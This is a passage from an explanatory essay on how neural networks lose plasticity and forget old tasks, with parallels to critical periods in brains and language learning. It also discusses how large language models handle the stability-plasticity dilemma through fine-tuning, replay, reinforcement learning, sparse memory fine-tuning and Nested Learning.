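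Growing weights also cause some networks to lose the ability to learn. In one of Nakatsuka and Kubo's small experiments, limiting each unit's incoming weights kept accuracy on late tasks at 86%, while accuracy in the same network without the limit fell to chance (10%). On a task with real labels, though, the limit made a similar network slightly worse.

Large weights can slow learning by making the error surface steeper. In the two-layer network used earlier to illustrate drift, with an input of 1, half the squared error has a maximum curvature of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ at a solution. This is 5 for weights of 1 and 2, but 16.25 for the equivalent pair 4 and 0.5. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the highest safe rate falls from 0.4 to 0.12.

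*SingularClip* (2026) describes how the effective learning rate gradually falls in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale their units' sums so that overall growth in the weights doesn't affect the layer's output. If all the weights before such a layer grow tenfold, the gradient becomes ten times smaller, and each step of plain gradient descent is a hundredth as large relative to the weights.

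*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), an earlier paper from Lyle's group, rejected both dead units and weight size as causes. Across 128 networks that learned from rewards, each measure was associated with better plasticity in some tasks and worse plasticity in others. I don't think that settles it, because one cause can hide another. Lyle and colleagues later pointed out that a network full of dead units passes back little gradient, so its weights stop growing. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) adds that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, then shrinks the dead units' weights with nothing to offset the shrinkage. As a result, the most damaged network can have the smallest weights.

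The case for effective rank as a cause is much weaker. Two remedies that reduced the loss of plasticity on the permuted digits left the network with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a high rank doesn't guarantee plasticity either. Suppose 98 of 100 inputs each activate their own hidden unit, and the last two activate none. The effective rank is 98, close to the maximum, but gradient descent can never teach the network to give different answers to the last two.

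### A surface both too steep and too flat

*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks lose plasticity because the error surface becomes flat in too many directions. This is compatible with the finding that the surface gets steeper, because it can flatten in some directions while getting steeper in others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The learning rate must stay below 0.02 to avoid diverging in the steep direction. At 0.01, one step reaches the minimum in the steep direction, but it takes 69 steps to get halfway there in the flat one. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in both in a single step.

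In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, older networks did learn in this slow way, with their error on new tasks falling more gradually instead of getting stuck at a high level. The paper also compares gradient descent with random weight changes of the same size. The steepest directions grew steeper in both cases, but much faster under gradient descent, so drift from the starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Lewandowski and colleagues found that flattening coincided with the loss of plasticity, and that remedies which preserved plasticity also preserved curvature. This suggests that curvature matters, but dead units and large weights also change the surface, so several different causes may reduce plasticity through their effect on curvature.

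None of the usual measures reliably tracks plasticity loss. For example, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that one of their small language models kept losing plasticity after its share of nearly inactive units had stopped rising.

Networks lose more of their ability to learn when tasks change suddenly. When Lyle and colleagues reshuffled 1% of the labels at a time, the network was hardly affected, but reshuffling them all at once damaged it severely. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also reports that the problem is smaller when tasks change gradually. Networks can still lose the ability to learn without sudden changes, as the robot's network did when it collapsed on a floor that never changed.

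### Replacing the least useful units

A newly initialised network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to keep supplying these advantages during training. After each ordinary gradient step, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit. If $h$ is the unit's activity and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, the score becomes

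$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for instance those less than 1,000 updates old.
3. It picks the unit with the lowest score among the rest, at a rate that replaces about one unit in every 200 updates in a layer of 512.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers at first.

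This kept accuracy from declining on the ImageNet pairs and removed the loss in the experiment with 100 kinds of object. On the 5,000th ImageNet pair, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the pictures, while a new network needed about 125. The older network had evidently kept features useful for new tasks.

The method may not preserve what the network learned from old tasks. Suppose a unit responds only to zeros and ones, and the network is now learning twos and threes. Because the unit is inactive, its score falls by 1% per update and has lost 99% of its value after 459 updates. The program may then replace the unit, however important it was to the old task. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not tackle the forgetting problem" and suggest using a score that reflects a longer history. This would protect units that matter to old tasks, roughly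 as elastic weight consolidation protects weights.

### Shrinking, shaking and straightening

Shrink and perturb changes every weight a little instead of replacing a few units. The program multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 and adds random noise:

$$w \leftarrow \lambda w + \text{noise}$$

Shrinking the weights alone can be fairly harmless. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies every output by 0.73, so the network's top answer stays the same. Adding noise can revive dead units, but it also degrades what the weights had stored. On the permuted digits, the method almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, but too much noise made that loss worse and too little had no effect.

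Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change that restores a good starting point. A table of weights $W$ usually amplifies some directions of its input far more than others. FIRE replaces it with the nearest table $\widetilde{W}$ that treats them all equally:

$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \lVert W-\widetilde{W}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde{W}^{\top}\widetilde{W}=I$$

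The exact answer is $W(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$, which is slow to compute for large tables. The program instead approximates it by dividing $W$ by its overall size and repeating the step $X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5XX^{\top}X$ about five times. If a table scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, five rounds change these factors to 1 and 0.25. The ratio between them falls from 30 to 4, so in practice FIRE can still treat directions quite unequally.

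Han and colleagues applied FIRE whenever new pictures arrived. Accuracy dipped only slightly, whereas a full reset caused a sharp drop. Afterwards, FIRE matched or beat most of the alternatives. Methods that reset single units did poorly in these tests. Han and colleagues suggest that such methods help a network fit its training pictures more than they help it recognise new ones.

It is hard to judge how much old knowledge FIRE erases, because the networks kept training on the old data and could relearn anything they lost. Han and colleagues measure stability by how little the weights move, but a small movement can still change the network's answers. In the example, a direction that the network barely responded to after training becomes a quarter as strong as the main one.

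Lyle and colleagues used a simpler remedy that combines normalisation layers with a penalty on large weights. Accuracy tended to improve over their 20 tasks. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested similar normalisation over 500 tasks without the penalty, and the network still lost plasticity. The penalty may be essential, or 20 tasks may be too few to tell whether the remedy works.

### Critical periods with and without brakes

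Animals can lose plasticity too. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in young kittens for weeks or months. After they reopened the eye, few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens saw poorly with it. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. Neuroscientists call a sensitive stage like this a critical period.

Brains have molecular brakes that help to end these periods. One is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around certain inhibitory cells as they mature. In 2002 Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, and closing one eye could then change the cells' responses again. A perineuronal net only loosely resembles a dead unit in an artificial network. It protects circuits that already function, and the cells inside it keep working. A dead unit is an accident of training and contributes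 nothing to the network.

Artificial networks can have critical periods even without a built-in mechanism that limits plasticity. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained networks on blurred pictures, similar to what a child with a cataract sees, and then switched to clear ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never did as well as those trained only on clear pictures. This happened even when the learning rate was constant, so a planned slowing of learning can't explain it. White noise did less harm than blur, presumably because the networks learned nothing from noise but learned from blurred pictures that fine detail doesn't exist. Rearing kittens in the dark likewise delays the end of their critical period.

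This parallel has more substance because changing the quality of early input had a similar lasting effect in both cases. A network's sensitivity to blur also closely followed its Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to measure importance. Early learning alone can therefore produce a critical period. But the experiment with rats shows that brains also use brakes, so learning doesn't fully explain critical periods in animals.

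### Learning a language late

People who start a new language as adults seldom master its grammar as fully as those who start as children. In 2018 Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker analysed a grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people and estimated that the ability to learn grammar declines sharply at around 17. A later reanalysis of their data found a steadier decline in some groups. Adults and children also spend different amounts of time with the language, and adults already know another one, so age alone may not explain the difference.

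Mermillod and colleagues' 2013 paper *The stability-plasticity dilemma* puts catastrophic forgetting and such age-limited learning at opposite ends of one continuum. The single-weight example in the discussion of replay shows how one system can produce both. The weight loses the old task if it is trained only on the new one, but never learns the new task properly if it is trained equally on both. An adult who speaks a first language all day may have similar trouble learning a second.

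However, that weight can still change. It would adapt fully to the new task once the old practice stopped, whereas a dead unit would stay dead. The continuum therefore describes competition between old and new habits well, but it doesn't cover the damage that Dohare and colleagues found.

Some models of word learning lose plasticity by design. In a self-organising map, each new word changes the best-matching unit and its neighbours, and the size of this neighbourhood usually shrinks on a fixed timetable. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* notes that the network often can't learn new words once the neighbourhood is very small. DevLex-II, a model of children learning one or two languages, adjusts the neighbourhood's size as it learns instead of following a fixed timetable. Because the programmer chooses the fixed timetable, a model that uses one can imitate a critical period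 without explaining why it happens.

### New cells and weaker synapses

Adult rodents keep growing new nerve cells in part of the hippocampus. For a few weeks, these cells are more excitable and change more easily than their older neighbours. Researchers still dispute how many such cells adult humans grow. Continual backpropagation similarly adds inexperienced units and gives them time to mature, although Dohare and colleagues trace their method to older engineering ideas about generating and testing features. Unlike the brain's new cells, which join an existing circuit, each new unit in the algorithm replaces an old one.

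Adding new units may cause forgetting in both brains and artificial networks. In 2014, Akers and colleagues found that mice that had learned to fear a place were more likely to forget that fear if the growth of new brain cells was then increased. New cells form new connections and can disturb old ones, so a brain may lose memories when it adds cells, even if it doesn't delete any.

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed a process that is closer to shrinking a network's weights. Under their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, learning strengthens synapses overall during the day, and sleep weakens them again, which saves energy and restores the capacity to learn. In 2017 their group measured thousands of synapses in mice and found that the contact area between cells was about 18% smaller after sleep than after a period awake.

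Sleep and uniform weight shrinking are partly similar in mechanism, since both undo a general growth in connection strength that would otherwise limit learning. But multiplying every weight by 0.9 takes the most from the largest weights, while the largest synapses in the mice hardly shrank. If those synapses hold well-established memories, sleep could make room for new learning while losing less old knowledge than uniform shrinking does.

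## How do large language models face the dilemma?

Developers of large language models mostly avoid the dilemma by freezing the weights. A language model is a network, usually a transformer, that learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes modern language models as "typically static after deployment". Because the weights don't change while people use such a model, it keeps what it learned in training but stores nothing new in them.

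New information instead enters through the context window, the text that the model processes at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. If a user writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can use the new day in its next answer without changing any of its weights. A program can also save facts outside the model for later conversations and paste the relevant ones into the context, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

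For each piece of text in the context, a transformer's attention layers compute a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ and store both. A later piece of text produces a query $q$, and the layer returns a weighted average of the stored values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

A new fact adds entries and leaves the old ones unchanged, as in French's lookup table. But the entries share a fixed total of attention. A relevant entry whose score $q \cdot k$ is 5 points above all the others gets 60% of the attention among 100 other entries and 1.5% among 10,000. Real models have many attention layers and can learn to produce larger differences in score, so this example exaggerates the problem. Still, a long context can make an old fact harder to find even though nothing has overwritten it.

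### Is the context window a hippocampus?

A large language model's weights learn slowly from a vast number of examples, while its context stores a single event immediately, and a partial cue can retrieve it. This division resembles the one described by the theory of complementary learning systems.

In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus replays an event until the neocortex has learned it. Language models normally lack this kind of transfer, because nothing trains their weights on a conversation after it ends. Saved notes remain text that the model has to process again each time. Developers can add old conversations to a later model's training data, but they do this only occasionally, and it is not part of how the model works.

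The Google researchers who proposed Nested Learning, a method described below, instead compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, such as HM, who could follow a conversation but didn't remember it later. On this view, the context window corresponds to the short-term memory HM still had, and the saved notes are more like a diary. The two comparisons conflict, because the context window can't correspond to both the hippocampus and the memory that remains without one. The context window stores events after a single exposure, as a hippocampus does, but it doesn't train the slow system, and that training is the part of the theory that addresses the dilemma.

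Retrieving stored text may be enough for facts. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call retrieval the natural solution today for the factual tasks they tested. They doubt that it suits reasoning or coding, where it is hard to know what to retrieve, and they would like models to get better at coding with experience. That means changing the model's weights, which again risks losing old abilities while learning new ones.

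### What fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning means training a model further after its pretraining on a large body of text. Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using many paraphrases of one fact at each step. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Fine-tuning all the weights cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small tables of numbers added to them, cut it by 71%. Pretraining makes networks more resistant to forgetting, but evidently not enough to prevent large losses in this kind of training.

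The same drop in score can come from different changes inside a model. In the smallest two-layer network, an input of 1 is multiplied by a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2, so the answer is 2. If later training reduces the second weight to 0, the answer becomes 0, but the hidden unit still responds to the input, and resetting the second weight restores the answer. If training reduces the first weight to 0 instead, the answer also becomes 0, but the hidden unit no longer responds, and no change to the second weight can restore the answer.

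In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these cases. They fine-tuned models on sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, such as sorting news by topic or identifying what a bank customer wants, and measured forgetting in three ways. The first used the model's own output layer, which had been trained with the rest of the model. The second froze the rest of the model and trained a new classifier, called a probe, on its hidden activity. The third used no classifier and measured how well separated the hidden patterns for different classes were.

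With plain fine-tuning, six text-generating models lost an average of 86.7 points on earlier tasks when researchers tested them using the models' own output layers. Probes showed almost no loss in a group of models built for classification. When researchers measured how separate the hidden patterns were, the loss was somewhere in between.

Kim and colleagues then froze three text-generating models after the last task and retrained only the output layer. L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL protect old tasks with replay, distillation or both. A model trained on all the tasks together scored 96.4% on average.

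| Training method | Accuracy with the model's own output layer | Accuracy after retraining the output layer | Share of the gap to joint training closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

Most of what looked like forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the output layer and the rest of the model, but some loss was real. After plain fine-tuning, the models remained about 44 points short of joint training on FewRel, a task about the relations between people, places and things named in a sentence. They recovered almost completely on TACRED, a similar task.

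### Did the model remember, or did the test teach it?

Retraining an output layer takes labelled examples of the old tasks, so the new layer might learn a task afresh from features the model had before fine-tuning. One way to check is to test a retrained layer on a task before and after the model trains on it. Even with retrained output layers, accuracy rose by 71 to 76 points on average when the models learned a task, so the rest of the model had learned something, and it usually kept what it learned.

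The probes fail this check. Their scores rose by less than 5 points on average when a model trained on a task, so there was little gain to lose afterwards. On TACRED, for example, one text-generating model's accuracy rose by 94.4 points with its own output layer but by only 4.9 with retrained ones, presumably because pretraining had already supplied the features the task needed.

Knowledge that the model retains but can't use takes little retraining to restore. In four tests with a model of about a billion weights, Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer on roughly one stored example per class, which raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. Hetherington and Seidenberg found similar hidden knowledge in 1989 with their savings measure. The new results may not carry over to ordinary conversation, because each task had its own set of labels, which makes the output layer especially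 likely to favour recent answers.

The dilemma also appears in a model's hidden patterns, so repairing the output layer wouldn't end it. On a set of banking questions, these patterns lost less of their separation on old tasks with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (1.9 points against 3.7), but also gained less on new ones (2.7 against 6.1). Across many models and measures, retention and gain had an average correlation of −0.74. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the score just after learning a task counts towards the gain and against the retention. If that score is too high by chance, the model will seem to have both learned more and forgotten more.

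### Mixing in old text

The most direct remedy is to mix old training text with the new. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued pretraining language models on new text, raising the learning rate again and then lowering it. When old text made up 5% of the mixture for new English material, or 25% for German, the models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on the old and new text together.

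Small shares of old examples can be enough, as they were for the two-weight unit, because replay only has to correct recent damage. A language model can also generate imitations of its old examples itself, so it doesn't need the separate generator that Shin and colleagues used for pictures.

The cost of rehearsal is growing, and Lin and colleagues point out that current models are also trained in several rounds, first on general text and later to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A developer who adds new knowledge has to preserve the results of every round. Someone who downloads a model may not have the original training data.

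This remedy came from machine learning. Networks are normally trained on mixed examples, and McClelland and colleagues brought the idea into neuroscience with their theory.

### Training on the model's own answers

The choice of new examples also matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways to teach a language model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks.

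Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models that reached the same level on the new task through supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning models' scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks. The same difference appeared when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can.

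Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model's answers from where they began. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the new one, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. One model learns to give fewer wrong answers while still giving A and B in the same proportion as before. Another learns to copy a teacher who always writes B.

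| | Before training | Own answers, filtered | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| Answer B (correct) | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both models end up 99% correct, but copying the teacher required a much larger change, most of it unnecessary.

The researchers tested the idea in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, in which any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had learned earlier. The KL divergence, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights accounted for much less, 58% even when the researchers weighted them by the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, the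 KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Two further experiments show that this is more than a correlation. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the network's answers least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its mistakes, as another group had proposed. In the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers caused little forgetting, while training on both right and wrong answers from outside the model caused a lot, so the benefit came from the source of the answers.

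Shenfeld and colleagues don't claim to know why a change measured on the new task predicts damage to old ones. Part of the reason is probably that training a model on its own answers produces small corrections. When a network trains on an answer to which it gives probability $p$, the first correction to that answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.4 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.99 for one with a 1% chance. In the formula for interference, the damage to an old item grows with the size of the correction.

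Reinforcement learning depends on the model already giving the right answer some of the time. If a correct answer has a one-in-a-million chance, the model needs about a million attempts on average to earn its first reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to improving a skill than to teaching a new fact, such as somebody's new telephone number. The experiments used fairly small models, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds in the largest ones. Their explanation comes from probability theory, not neuroscience.

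### Changing a few hundred memory slots

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, sparse memory fine-tuning, is better suited to new facts. They replaced part of one layer of their model with a million memory slots, each with a key and a value, as in attention. These keys and values are weights, so they last, unlike the entries in a context window. For each piece of text, the model uses only the 32 best-matching slots in each of four parallel lookups.

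Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The program therefore looks for slots that are specific to the new fact. It scores each slot $i$ by

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new batch of text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those background batches use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that accounts for 0.5% of the new batch's lookups and is used in 9 background batches scores 0.023, while a slot that accounts for 1% but is used in every background batch scores zero. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes the rest of the model.

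With sparse fine-tuning, the score on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. When slots were chosen by how often the new fact used them, without the background comparison, the model learned about as well but forgot more. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which slots are chosen, as well as how many. The comparison between methods is slightly less reliable because sparse fine-tuning used plain gradient descent while the others used Adam, but sparse fine-tuning still forgot less when they all used a version of Adam.

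The background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning, so they protect what the model learned in pretraining but give no special protection to facts it learns later. If each new fact changed 500 of the million slots at random, about 61% of an earlier fact's slots would be untouched after 1,000 more facts, but fewer than 1% after 10,000. Related facts probably share slots more often than they would by chance. The experiment stopped at 1,000 facts, so the results don't cover whether this overlap becomes a problem as more are added.

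A successor, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pretrained language models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning produced little learning and badly damaged performance on mathematics problems. A second way to score slots, based on KL divergence, improved retention when the new material gave only a weak signal, but its effect on the balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task.

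Updating a few slots out of a million resembles the sparse patterns of the hippocampus, but the scoring rule comes from document retrieval, where search engines use it to find the words that distinguish one document from others. Lin and colleagues compare their approach to elastic weight consolidation, which drew partly on experiments with mouse synapses, so any influence from neuroscience was indirect.

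### Layers that learn at different speeds

In a standard language model, the context changes with every word, while the weights stay fixed during use. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, adds update rates between these two extremes. It treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. Their test model, Hope, has a chain of blocks that update at different intervals.

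Suppose three blocks update every 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, and each update applies the sum of the corrections since the last one. Opposing corrections cancel out before the slowest block changes, so it learns mainly what stays true for a long time.

Updating less often doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. If the model spends 100,000 steps on a new subject, most corrections will push the weights in the same direction, and even the slowest block will change ten times in that direction. As in the penguin simulation, slower learning mostly delays the damage. Benna and Fusi's linked beakers do more to preserve a memory, because the slow levels also pull the fast ones back toward their earlier values.

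When Google announced Hope, it reported that the model did better than standard transformers at predicting text, common-sense reasoning and finding facts in long documents. These results suggest that Hope is a good language model, but they are weaker evidence that it could learn from months of use without forgetting.

Behrouz and colleagues cite the brain's lifelong plasticity and its rhythms of different frequencies as inspiration for a model that learns at several speeds. But much of their method for building it comes from a mathematical observation about training algorithms. Momentum, for example, is a running average of past corrections, so it can be treated as a small memory.

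### Does AI still need the brain as a model?

Artificial networks began as a theory of nerve cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how, in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts accidentally laid a foundation for AI by describing the nerve cell as a device that is either on or off. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte argues that recent AI systems owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". His citation analysis suggests that neuroscientists mostly get tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

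Two commentaries published with Duarte's article on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argue that the influence is larger. One argues that citations miss ideas that people carried from one field to the other. A citation count could also miss indirect influence, as sparse memory fine-tuning illustrates, because a paper can cite elastic weight consolidation without citing the work on synapses behind it. The other points out that many design choices in current AI resemble supposed properties of the brain. This is weaker evidence of influence because engineers can arrive at a similar design independently, as they did with the scoring rule from document retrieval.

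The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* predicts that neuroscience and AI will keep diverging. It argues that digital computers allow a richer range of mathematical operations than biological networks, and that computer hardware improves faster than neuroscience advances. The stability-plasticity dilemma offers some support for this view. A computer can store exact copies of old examples, save a model before changing it, and start from scratch if the result is bad. A brain can't do any of these things, so some of its solutions may be ways to work around limits that computers don't have.

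Other researchers look at what machines still do badly. Adam Marblestone said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't know why language models need so much more data than people, and argued for making neuroscience powerful enough to find out. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists inadequate learning as one of three main gaps in current AI. It recommends learning at several timescales, controlled by signals like the brain's chemical messengers.

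David Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also holds a post at Stanford. He co-wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which called for more research joining neuroscience and AI and described neuroscience as an important driver of progress in AI. In an October 2026 interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, he discusses how the two fields have diverged and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's summary, AI helps neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term.

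Language models could use a rule for deciding which experiences should change their weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning controls where a fact is stored, and reinforcement learning limits how much the model's answers change, but a person still chooses the training material for both. Sun and colleagues' theory of the hippocampus proposes a rule, which is to transfer what is predictable enough to help with new cases and keep the rest as separate memories. A language model could follow it by storing a user's general way of working in its weights and the date of next week's meeting in its notes.
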